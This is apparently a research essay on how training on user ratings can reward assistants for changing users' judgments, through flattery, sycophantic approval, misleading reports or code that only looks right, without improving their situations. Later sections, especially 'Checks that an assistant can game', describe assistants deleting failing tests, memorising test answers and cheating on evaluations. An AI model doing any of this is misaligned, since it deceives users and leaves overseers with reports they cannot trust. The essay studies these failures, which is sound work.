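A developer who knew exactly what raters infer from what they see could correct for it. In four small simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. A version that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those to luck. Even with this correction, ratings can't be used to tell apart two outcomes that look identical to the rater. Developers would also find it very hard to learn what real users infer from a blank log.

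The most serious problem for hindsight ratings may be that users can depend on the assistant itself to learn how things turned out. Lang and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the assistant can't directly tell the user about outcomes, but they give the example of an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing. The client then judges the advice by the adviser's own reports. An assistant in this position needs little extra effort to maintain a false judgment, since it can do so in reports it has to send anyway.

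### What hindsight can miss

Waiting for real results is slow, and deliberately exposing people to bad advice would be unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the results. They argue that even an inaccurate simulation can help, because the assistant gains nothing by making rosier claims if the simulation doesn't treat those claims as evidence. To test this, they replaced the large simulator with the same small model they were training. True utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12 but stayed far above the −0.71 that immediate ratings had produced.

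That deals with the incentive to exaggerate but not with a simulator that is consistently wrong. The shop's simulator only had to determine whether a listed product had a listed feature, whereas one for the deposit case would have to predict a landlord's reply and perhaps a judge's decision. If it wrongly predicted that landlords always give in to a firm letter, training would favour firm letters even where they provoke a costly fight.

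A simulation also covers only a limited period. Liang and colleagues prove that the part of the outcome a rater misses shrinks geometrically as the period of hindsight grows. Suppose each month matters 90% as much as the month before, and the rater sees everything from the first day to the twelfth month. The months after that could still account for 0.9¹³, or about 25%, of the largest possible difference between two answers. After two years the figure is 7%. A rater would need more than a few weeks of hindsight to judge advice about a pension, though that would be ample for advice about a television.

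Some harms never become visible to the user. In the human study, participants who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. If a chatbot had wrongly talked someone out of buying a suitable television, that person would have missed a good purchase without learning anything that would lower their second rating. The tenant who gives up a valid claim is in the same position. A simulator could show what would have happened if the user had acted, but the developer would have to simulate the option the user rejected as well as the one they chose.

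Even people who see the result may not judge it by the standard they started with. Someone who kept the wrong television for a month may have stopped caring about 8K, and people in choice-blindness experiments came to prefer options they had originally rejected. Adaptation can also reduce the reward for real help. A user whose program has worked for a month may no longer give credit for the repair. In the repeated-rounds model, this lowers the share of improvement that carries over into later ratings, even when the improvement lasts.

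Adaptation also makes it hard to tell satisfied users from misled ones. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got more thumbs-up than usual. They suggest this may reflect a weakness of training on short-term preferences, but it could also reflect a lasting wish to defer to the assistant. If the same users rated those conversations again six months later, a sharp fall in ratings would favour the first explanation. Unchanged ratings would be harder to interpret, because users might have wanted to defer all along, grown used to deferring, or never found out how it had harmed them.

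## Personal advice, disputes and learning, where improvement is expensive

The chatbot in the shop experiment could help a customer by telling them one true thing about a television. Help with a family quarrel, a career or a maths exam takes longer to work, and someone other than the assistant has to make much of the effort.

### Four links against one

Suppose a man hasn't spoken to his sister since they argued about who should pay for their father's care, and he asks an assistant what to do. To improve his situation, the advice has to be right for his sister and their quarrel. He has to act on it, perhaps by writing a letter he would rather not write, and she has to respond. The result also has to matter to him, because exchanging polite Christmas cards may leave him about as unhappy as before.

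Give each of these links a probability of 0.6, assuming the earlier ones have held. The chance that all four hold is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.1296,

or about 13%. The assistant could instead tell him that his sister was unreasonable and that he has nothing to apologise for. That works if he believes it, which is a single step, so at the same 0.6 it succeeds 60% of the time.

Either reply is about a page long. If successful reassurance and a successful reconciliation earned the same rating, the cost ratio would be 0.1296 divided by 0.6, or about 0.22. For the ratio to reach 1, a reconciliation would have to earn 4.6 times as many points as reassurance, which a five-star scale barely allows.

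Better advice from the assistant strengthens only one of the links. Even if the advice were always right, the chance of success would rise only from 13% to 22%, because the letter could still fail, the sister might not reply as hoped, and the result might have little value.

The chain also makes good advice hard to learn from ratings, even if users wait to see the outcome before rating. Suppose a developer compares two versions of the assistant, and the newer one gives the right advice 80% of the time instead of 60%. The success rate rises from 13% to 17%. The developer needs about 1,100 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. If the newer version is instead better at reassurance, and succeeds 80% of the time instead of 60%, about 80 conversations with each are enough.

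The figure of 0.6 is only an illustration, and treating the chain as all-or-nothing understates the benefit in some ways. Writing the letter might relieve the man even if his sister never answers. He can also try again, and five independent attempts would give him an even chance of at least one success, though few people would send five such letters. Real links also differ in strength, and researchers have measured some of them.

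### How good the advice is

The assistant has more control over the quality of its advice than over any other step in improving the user's situation, and this step may already be the strongest. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. For each one they collected the top-rated reply and another well-rated reply, and had GPT-4o and GPT-5 write their own. Teachers, fitness coaches, counsellors and other people with experience of giving advice then compared the four replies without knowing who wrote them.

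The raters ranked both models above the best human replies, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o also beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. But the raters judged only how the advice read, since nobody followed up with the people who had asked for it. The study suggests that an assistant can, with very little effort, write advice that experienced people find sound. Whether the advice does any good depends on the other three links.

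### A trial of personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The institute followed 2,302 adults, who broadly matched the British population, for long enough to see whether they acted on the advice.

Each participant chose a topic from health, careers and relationships and answered questions about it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight groups, participants discussed their problem with the model. These groups differed in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions asked for specific or general advice, and whether the model could see the participant's personal details. The ninth group, the control, talked about their hobbies. About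 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. GPT-4o also gave advice in conversations about hobbies, making about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. Access to personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People didn't become clearly more cautious when the advice had larger consequences, and 62% of those with the most severe problems still reported following it. These figures are self-reported, so some participants may have misremembered or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

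If the reports are roughly right, people act on an assistant's advice at a higher rate than the 0.6 in the example. But acting on it didn't leave them measurably better off than the control group. The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on subjects such as mood, sleep, work and social life, into a single wellbeing score. Straight after the conversation, the score of people who had discussed a problem had fallen by 0.09 relative to the hobby group. Two to three weeks later the gap was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

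Everyone in the trial had a conversation, so the trial can't show whether either kind was better than none. It found only that 20 minutes talking about a personal problem did no more lasting good than 20 minutes talking about a hobby.

The result also doesn't rule out large gains for a few people. If 13% of participants had a success that raised their wellbeing by 0.3 on this scale, the average would rise by 0.04, which is at the upper edge of the researchers' estimate. An improvement that reaches one user in eight is hard to detect in an average, and it would be just as hard to detect in an assistant's training data.

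This trial gives mixed evidence that judgments are easier to change than situations. Three quarters of people did something about their problem but reported faring no better than people who had chatted about a hobby, which supports the idea that improvement is hard. However, a wellbeing questionnaire also records a judgment. If a pleasant conversation could easily change how people see their lives, the hobby group's early advantage might have lasted, but it was gone within three weeks. It may be easy to raise people's ratings of a conversation without changing how they judge their lives.

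That is enough for the argument, because developers train on ratings of conversations, but it does change the likely harm. Users would give high marks to conversations that had done little for them, but they wouldn't spend the following months wrongly believing that all was well. The trial tests this only weakly, since nobody told GPT-4o to console anyone and each person talked to it once.

The two routes may even help each other. In a post hoc analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice from conversations that contained more flattery, although a combined measure of sycophancy showed no clear effect. This is a correlation, and people who invite flattery may also be more inclined to take advice. But if flattery does make people act on advice, a little of it could make good advice more likely to improve their situation.

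### Taking the user's side

In three experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues varied how far the model sided with the user, which the advice trial didn't do (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026).

The researchers first measured how often assistants take the user's side unprompted. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. In one example reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of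 bins unfortunate.

In each of the first two experiments, about 800 people imagined being at fault in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. One experiment also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either took their side or didn't. The table shows how much the approving version changed people's answers on seven-point scales.

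| Answer | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated author varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair things | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The response was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| The adviser is capable | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| The adviser has integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| I would come back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

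Across the experiments, people rated the approving answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. Cheng and colleagues reported 9% for the live chat alone in a 2025 preprint of the paper. Willingness to repair the relationship fell by 10% in the live chat and by up to 28% in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

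The live chat dealt with events in the participants' own lives, which none of the persuasion experiments did. Its shift of 1.03 points is about 17% of the distance from one end of the seven-point scale to the other. In the British policy debates, an AI moved people 13% of the way along the scale compared with a neutral conversation. People's views of their own quarrels therefore seem to be at least roughly as easy to shift as their views on policy. However, the 17% is the gap between people who met approval and people who met disapproval, so it is larger than a comparison with a neutral group would give. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because they had found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

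The same design does not show whether users reward approval or punish criticism. This makes no difference for training, which depends only on the gap between the two scores. An approving reply is no harder to write than a disapproving one, so the assistant can raise its quality score by half a point with almost no extra effort.

Honest criticism, by contrast, lowers the immediate rating by 0.46 points. When an assistant correctly tells a user that they were in the wrong, the user still has to apologise, the other person has to accept, and the result has to matter. If each has a 0.6 probability, the chance of all three is 22%. If a later rating counts as much as the immediate one, the reconciliation has to add about 2.1 points to the later rating to make up for the initial loss. The critical replies in the live chat already averaged about 5 out of 7, so the scale doesn't have that many points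 left. Later ratings could still favour criticism if users who had received approval rated it lower after the other person had stayed silent for long enough, but nobody has tested whether they do.

The obvious remedies did little. Giving the replies a cool, machine-like tone didn't weaken their effect on people's sense of being right. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less and rated it lower, but it shifted their view of the dispute just as much. Many described the approving model as objective or fair, and those who saw the adviser as more objective changed their views more. The approving replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which suggests that an assistant can change someone's judgment largely by leaving things out.

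These results are about intentions. Cheng and colleagues didn't find out whether anyone made peace, or whether the participants in the live chat had been at fault. Some were presumably right, and an assistant that told them so was accurate. All the participants were fluent English speakers in the United States, and people in other cultures may expect apologies earlier or later than Americans do.

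### Practice scores, exam scores and confidence

Learning involves a similar chain of steps, and the student has to do most of the thinking. But with learning, unlike with a quarrel, an exam can show whether the help worked.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils worked on practice problems, then took a short exam without books or computers. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only their notes and textbook. Another could also use a plain GPT-4 chat, much like ChatGPT. The third had a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Its instructions also included the correct solutions and common mistakes.

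| Measure | Notes and textbook | Plain GPT-4 chat | GPT-4 tutor with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score, with any AI available | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam score, without AI | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |
| How pupils thought they had done, compared with the textbook group | | No worse | Better |

The plain chat raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to the exam. Pupils in both groups overestimated their progress. Those with the plain chat didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam, although they had done about the same.

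Pupils using the plain chat most often asked it for the answer. Bastani and colleagues made the same request ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and GPT-4 was right only 51% of the time. Even so, they attributed the lower exam scores less to GPT-4's errors than to pupils relying on the chat and skipping the thinking that the practice was for.

The pupils in this trial overestimated how much they had learned because they had done well on problems with help. The trial involved no attempt to please or persuade them, and nobody trained the chatbots on their ratings. In domains like this, changing a user's judgment can take less effort than the persuasion experiments imply, because the judgment becomes more favourable as a by-product of the assistant doing what the user asked.

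### Tutors that worked

GPT-4 is now an old model, and later trials have found real gains. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a model Google adapted for teaching, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a pupil got a maths question wrong, Eedi's online platform gave them a standard written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM in which a human tutor checked every message before sending it.

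| Kind of help | Correct on retrying the same question | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, with a human tutor checking | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, with a plausible range from −1.4 to 12.4 points. The advantage over written hints is much more certain, but it shrinks from about 28 points on the retry to 10 on new material. A user or developer who looked only at the retry would have overestimated how much the pupils had learned.

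The human tutors approved about three quarters of LearnLM's messages with at most a tiny change. The most common reason for their edits, at 44%, was to adjust the pace before the pupil lost patience. LearnLM tended to keep asking why an answer was right after the pupil had found it and wanted to leave. Those questions may be part of why the teaching works, but a bored 14-year-old might well give them a thumbs-down if that were an option.

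*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with 7,200 students in 55 applied science, technology, engineering and maths classes over three terms. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, including practice tutors, coaches that asked questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to use the tools at once or wait a term. They compared each class's results, mainly from supervised paper exams, with its results in earlier years.

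Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when the researchers counted by student and by 0.26 when they counted by class. The larger increase would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. Satisfaction in the universities' own course evaluations didn't rise; the estimated change was −0.11 standard deviations, with a range from −0.31 to 0.10.

Course evaluations are an imprecise measure of whether AI tools help, since they also cover the lecturer, the timetable and everything else. When Li and colleagues asked students directly, 16 times as many said the AI tools had improved their education as said the tools had made it worse. Favourable answers like these can reflect either real help or a mistaken belief that the tool helped. The pupils in Turkey who used the hint-giving tutor believed it had helped their exam results, but it hadn't.

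A developer who trained on student satisfaction would therefore have had little reason to prefer the university tools, which worked, or to drop the plain chat in Turkey, which did harm. Exam scores would have distinguished the two. This makes learning a better prospect than family quarrels, because schools already pay for an independent measure of it.

The successful tools also took a lot of human work. The university instructors built and adjusted their own, with technical help from the researchers, and a trained tutor read everything LearnLM wrote. But not every good result needed a full term. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes a small experiment in which students learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor in their rooms as they did in class. There is also growing evidence of harm. FutureEd discusses *Faster Completion, Less Learning*,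 a June 2026 working paper that is not yet peer-reviewed, as part of a larger body of research on students who let AI do their thinking.

### Why users can't easily tell

In all these domains the results are slow. The sister may take months to reply, and it can take years to tell whether a change of career was a good decision. An exam comes sooner, but usually after the student has closed the chat and rated it.

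Users also lack a comparison case, since the man has only one sister and one quarrel with her. In the British advice trial, people who had followed the advice agreed more strongly that it had made them feel better than people who hadn't, by about one point on a five-point scale. Any of those who followed it could reasonably have concluded that discussing the problem had worked. But people in the control group who had followed advice about their hobbies reported the same benefit, which no participant could have known from their own case. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the people who act on advice may be the ones who were ready to change anyway. A pupil in Turkey likewise had no way of knowing what she would have scored after an hour with the textbook.

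Success also depends partly on how the user sees it. This applies least to learning, because a student's opinion doesn't change the exam result, though teachers also hope to give students confidence and interest. It applies most to quarrels and wellbeing. If an assistant persuades the man to stop resenting his sister over the money, it has changed his judgment and may also have fixed part of the problem, as a therapist might try to do. If it persuades him that he is better off without her, he may feel just as relieved, but an outsider would struggle to say whether his situation had improved.

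## Checkable tasks, where real improvement is cheap

People also ask assistants for things like a working spreadsheet formula. The argument fails for requests of this kind, because the assistant can do the whole job and the user can see straight away whether it worked. Changing the user's judgment takes more effort than improving the situation when:

- the assistant can finish the job itself, without needing the user to do something difficult or anyone else to agree
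- the result shows before the user rates the answer
- the user knows what they wanted and can recognise it
- the user soon finds out if the assistant claims a success that didn't happen.

If the assistant can do everything itself, improving the user's situation takes little effort because it doesn't depend on other people. Persuasion becomes difficult when the user can see the result and knows what it should look like, because the assistant has to argue against the evidence on the screen. *Checkability* is how easily and how soon the user can find out whether the situation really improved. It is low in the deposit case, where the landlord takes weeks to reply and the tenant doesn't know what a court would award.

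### A formula that returns an error

Suppose the treasurer of a tennis club keeps a list of 200 members in one sheet and their payments in another. A formula should look up each member's payment by membership number, but every row shows an error because one of the sheets stores those numbers as text. The treasurer pastes the formula into a chat and asks what is wrong.

The assistant can reply in about 30 words with a corrected formula that converts the text to numbers. Say this works 95% of the time. Convincing the treasurer that 200 errors are nothing to worry about might take 150 words and work 5% of the time. If we measure effort in words, a successful fix takes an average of 30/0.95, or about 32, and a successful persuasion takes 150/0.05, or 3,000. If both earn the same rating, persuasion takes about 95 times as much effort to earn it.

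These numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds even with large changes to them. If persuasion worked half the time, it would take 300 words per success, and the fix would still take fewer words per success unless the fix worked less than one time in ten.

A failed fix also does little harm. The treasurer sees a new error, pastes it into the chat and gets another suggestion a minute later. If each attempt independently has an 80% chance of working, there is a 96% chance that at least one of two will work. Training on such results can also improve the assistant quickly, because better formulas directly raise the success rate, whereas the success of better advice about the estranged sister still depended on three other links.

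The treasurer does need to know roughly what the sheet should show. An assistant could make all 200 errors disappear by using a spreadsheet function that replaces any error with a zero. A treasurer who has seen the money arrive will notice that the sheet shows no payments. But if the formula had failed for only three members, the zeros would look like unpaid subscriptions, and the treasurer might send reminders to people who had paid.

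### Lookup, translation, troubleshooting and forms

Other everyday requests meet only some of these conditions. People usually look up a fact because they don't know it, so they can't recognise a wrong answer. They may find out later, as when someone given the wrong closing time for a library arrives to a locked door, but a wrong date for a treaty can stay in an essay for good. If the assistant already knows the closing time, giving it takes no more effort than inventing one, but if it doesn't, inventing one takes less work than searching. A link to the library's own page lets the user check the answer in seconds, before rating it.

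Someone who reads both languages can easily check a translation. Someone who reads only English can tell whether the English version of a letter is fluent, but not whether it is accurate. A mistake in a translated menu becomes obvious when the food arrives, but one in a rental contract may not come up until the tenant moves out. Even so, for a common language, translating correctly probably takes the assistant no more effort than writing something fluent and wrong. Where that is true, training gives the assistant little incentive to produce the wrong version, even if nobody checks.

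Troubleshooting is usually easy to check, since the user can see whether the printer prints. Intermittent faults are an exception. Restarting a router may restore the connection for only a day, and the user may give a thumbs-up before it drops again.

An online benefits form immediately rejects an empty box or an impossible date, so the assistant can't pass off an incomplete application as finished. But the form will accept any plausible number as the applicant's income, and the applicant may not learn it was wrong until the agency demands its money back.

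### Half a million lines in eleven days

Software is especially easy to check when tests already exist. A test is a small program that runs part of the code and checks whether it produced the expected result.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large example. Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript code. Sumner, who created it, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors behind Bun's crashes. In May 2026, up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. The work cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges developers. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

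The team had written Bun's tests in a language other than Zig or Rust, so the same tests worked on both versions. On one Linux system, the tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. The new version was supposed to do what the old one did, and Claude could not turn a failed test into a pass by explaining it. Sumner accepted the new version once it passed every test on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted.

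Claude also reviewed its own work. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewing copies received only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. They found serious bugs in code that looked plausible and had compiled.

Even so, the new version broke 19 things that had worked before, all of which the team has since fixed. Most of the mistakes came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line ran in the debugging version but not in the released version, so a feature that updates a web page while someone edits it stopped working in some projects.

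Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used a then-unreleased Anthropic model, so this is an insider's account of the company's own product. Some outside support comes from the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), who found the names of 563 Rust files inside an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices.

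### From working code to useful software

Passing tests is only part of what most people want from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all the tools combined, developers saved 180% more sets of changes but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, notes that the researchers didn't estimate how the most independent agents affected releases, because those agents can't publish software themselves.

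Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. For example, if both contribute equally to the final product and human effort stays fixed, doubling the amount of code would raise final output by about 21%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%.

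The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common since mid-2025 in three of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

How much effort a real improvement takes therefore depends on what the user wants. The assistant can do everything needed if a developer wants a failing test to pass. But if the developer wants a product that people use, working code is only one step toward that, much like good advice about the sister. The developer will probably rate the code long before any customers arrive.

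### How much time did the assistant save?

Developers can check whether code runs, but they find it much harder to tell how much an assistant has helped them overall. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools.

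The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use it. Economics experts had predicted that AI would save 39% of the time, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Nobody tried to persuade these developers that they were working faster. They could see the finished code, but not how long the same task would have taken without AI. The pupils in Turkey who practised with a chatbot also couldn't see how they would have done without it.

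The tools in that trial date from early 2025, so its slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of current ones. METR (2026) ran a second trial, starting in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The newcomers took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30 and 50% of participants also said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

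Developers' own estimates are now much higher. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the gain in the value they produced were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgment, gave the lowest estimates of value. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

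A user can therefore rate each answer accurately and still be wrong about how useful the assistant is. An AI company that wants to reward real improvement in programming would do better to train on whether the code works than on how productive its users feel.

### Sound financial advice with a delayed benefit

Advice about saving and investing is much harder to check. An assistant can write a savings plan in a minute, but the user has to follow it for decades, and few users know what a good plan looks like. The advice may still be good. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing. They gave these requests to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, then simulated people following the answers from age 22 to 90.

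MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) summarises the results. The simulated people followed the recommendations of standard economic models more closely than real people do. They saved during their working lives, bought diversified share funds, and held a smaller proportion of shares after 45. The AI models were weaker at adjusting spending after a change in income and at rebalancing investments. They also didn't recommend drawing down savings steadily enough in retirement.

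Choukhmane was surprised, because the models could easily have told people what they wanted to hear. The result counts against a simple version of the argument, since an immediate rating contains almost no information about someone's wealth at 60. The models presumably learned conventional financial advice from text, and training on ratings didn't remove it. But the simulated people followed the advice without arguing or rating it, so the simulation doesn't show what the models would do if a user wanted approval for a bad investment.

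The quality of the advice also depended on who asked. Requests by people who knew little about finance led to 4.1% less wealth at 60 than requests by people who knew more, a difference of nearly $50,000. If that gap opened evenly from age 22, it would grow by about a tenth of a percentage point a year, too slowly for anyone to notice. Choukhmane and colleagues also found that the models recommended different amounts of investment in shares to men and women. About two thirds of the difference came from how men and women wrote their requests, and the rest remained when the requests were identical except for the stated gender.

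All these gains and losses are simulated. Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that very little is known about whether people act on the financial advice they get from AI.

The answers to other financial questions are easy to check. If an assistant says that a three-year loan of $10,000 at 6% costs about $304 a month, the user can confirm it with any loan calculator. So how easily an assistant can improve a user's situation doesn't depend only on the subject.

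### Running the code or skimming it

How well users can check code depends on what they know and whether they run it. A programmer who runs the code finds out whether it works, while someone who only skims it may be persuaded by tidy formatting and confidently worded comments. A shop owner who asks for a website can see that the pages load, but not that the site stores customers' passwords unprotected.

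Suppose working code takes 3 units of effort and earns 4 rating points from everyone. Code that only looks right takes 1 unit. It earns 4 points from users who skim it and nothing from those who run it. If a share *q* of users run the code before rating it, the code that only looks right earns 4(1 − *q*) points on average. The cost ratio is then

1/(4(1 − *q*)) ÷ 3/4 = 1/(3(1 − *q*)).

If half the users run the code, the ratio is 0.67, so code that only looks right earns more points per unit of effort than code that works. If 80% run it, the ratio rises to 1.67. Working code earns more per unit once over two thirds of users run it. For an easier job, where working code takes 1.25 units of effort, that threshold falls to one user in five. An assistant that could tell which users paste error messages back into the chat might still give the others code that only looks right.

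Running code once may not be enough, either. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, programmers tested the code and still approved more wrong programs after the model was trained.

Programmers in companies often check each other's code. They submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before it joins the main program. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

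| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and reviewers handled most of the extra work by approving changes without comment. Approval therefore became a weaker sign that someone had examined the code closely, so code that only looks right should be more likely to get approved.

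However, the study found no evidence that more bad code got through. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they add that reversals miss many defects and are a poor measure of how easy the code will be to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI tools, with no limits on their use, and developers chose when to adopt them. After controlling for company-wide changes, the researchers attributed to AI a rise of about 46% in each developer's pull requests, well short of a doubling.

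### After the easy gains

Even for checkable tasks, the way to earn the next rating point with the least effort can change. Suppose fixing the treasurer's formula takes one unit of effort and raises the rating from one star to four, or a third of a unit per star. A friendly remark about how well the treasurer has organised the sheet takes a tenth of a unit and adds a fifth of a star, or half a unit per star. At first, the remark takes 1.5 times as much effort per star as the fix.

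Once the formula works, a rarer fault may remain, such as a wrong total when a member pays twice. Fixing it might take 2 units and raise the average rating by only a tenth of a star, because few treasurers would notice. That is 20 units per star, so the cost ratio for the next star is 0.025, and the compliment takes far fewer units per star. Returns on improvement diminish, and the effect is stronger here because the remaining improvement is hard to see.

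The treasurer loses little, since the formula already works in nearly every case. The loss can be much larger if the remaining fault is a security hole. After the new version of Bun passed all its tests, the team put it through 11 rounds of security review. They also ran the parts that read code and data files 100 billion times on automatically generated input, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. A rating given on the day the tests passed could not have reflected any of that work.

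### Checks that an assistant can game

An automated check also gives the assistant a third way to get a high score. The assistant can change the check's result without improving the user's situation or trying to persuade anyone. It could delete a failing test, or write code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. Replacing the treasurer's errors with zeros works in a similar way. The user may then be satisfied, but only because they trust the check. Someone who has learned to doubt an assistant's explanations may still trust passing tests.

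METR (2026) could not reliably estimate the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, because the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat.

Gaming the tests is harder if the assistant can't see or edit all of them. Code that returns memorised answers passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, so it is no longer an easy substitute for working code. People can also inspect the testing process. Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running before accepting the new version of Bun.

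But somebody has to write the tests. The Bun project already had more than 57,000, along with an old program that showed what the new one should do. A user who asks for a new program usually has neither. If the assistant writes both the program and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, and the tests will pass even though the program is wrong.

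## When changing the judgment is the improvement

Some requests concern the user's own beliefs, rather than something like a spreadsheet formula, which works or fails whatever the user thinks of it. Suppose a man reads in his online medical record that a biopsy came back "negative", takes this for bad news, and lies awake all night. An assistant then tells him that "negative" means the laboratory found no cancer. This changes only his judgment, which is the help he needed.

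If a person's trouble consists of a mistaken belief, correcting the belief improves their situation. One short reply does both, so there are not two separate amounts of effort to compare. Such cases are an objection to the distinction between changing a user's judgment and improving the user's situation.

Two harder cases show how far the objection applies. A woman sees a cognitive therapist because she has decided, after one critical appraisal at work, that she is a failure. A widower keeps thinking that his wife would be alive if he had called the ambulance sooner. Nothing will bring her back, so help can only change how he thinks and lives now.

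### The Stoics and cognitive therapy

The Stoic philosopher Epictetus says in *The Enchiridion*, a short handbook from the early second century, that people are disturbed by their judgments about events rather than by the events themselves. For example, if death were terrible in itself, Socrates would have found it so, but he faced it calmly, so the terror must come from the opinion that death is terrible. Epictetus also holds that we control our opinions but not our bodies, property or reputations, so he concludes that anyone who wants to suffer less should work on their opinions.

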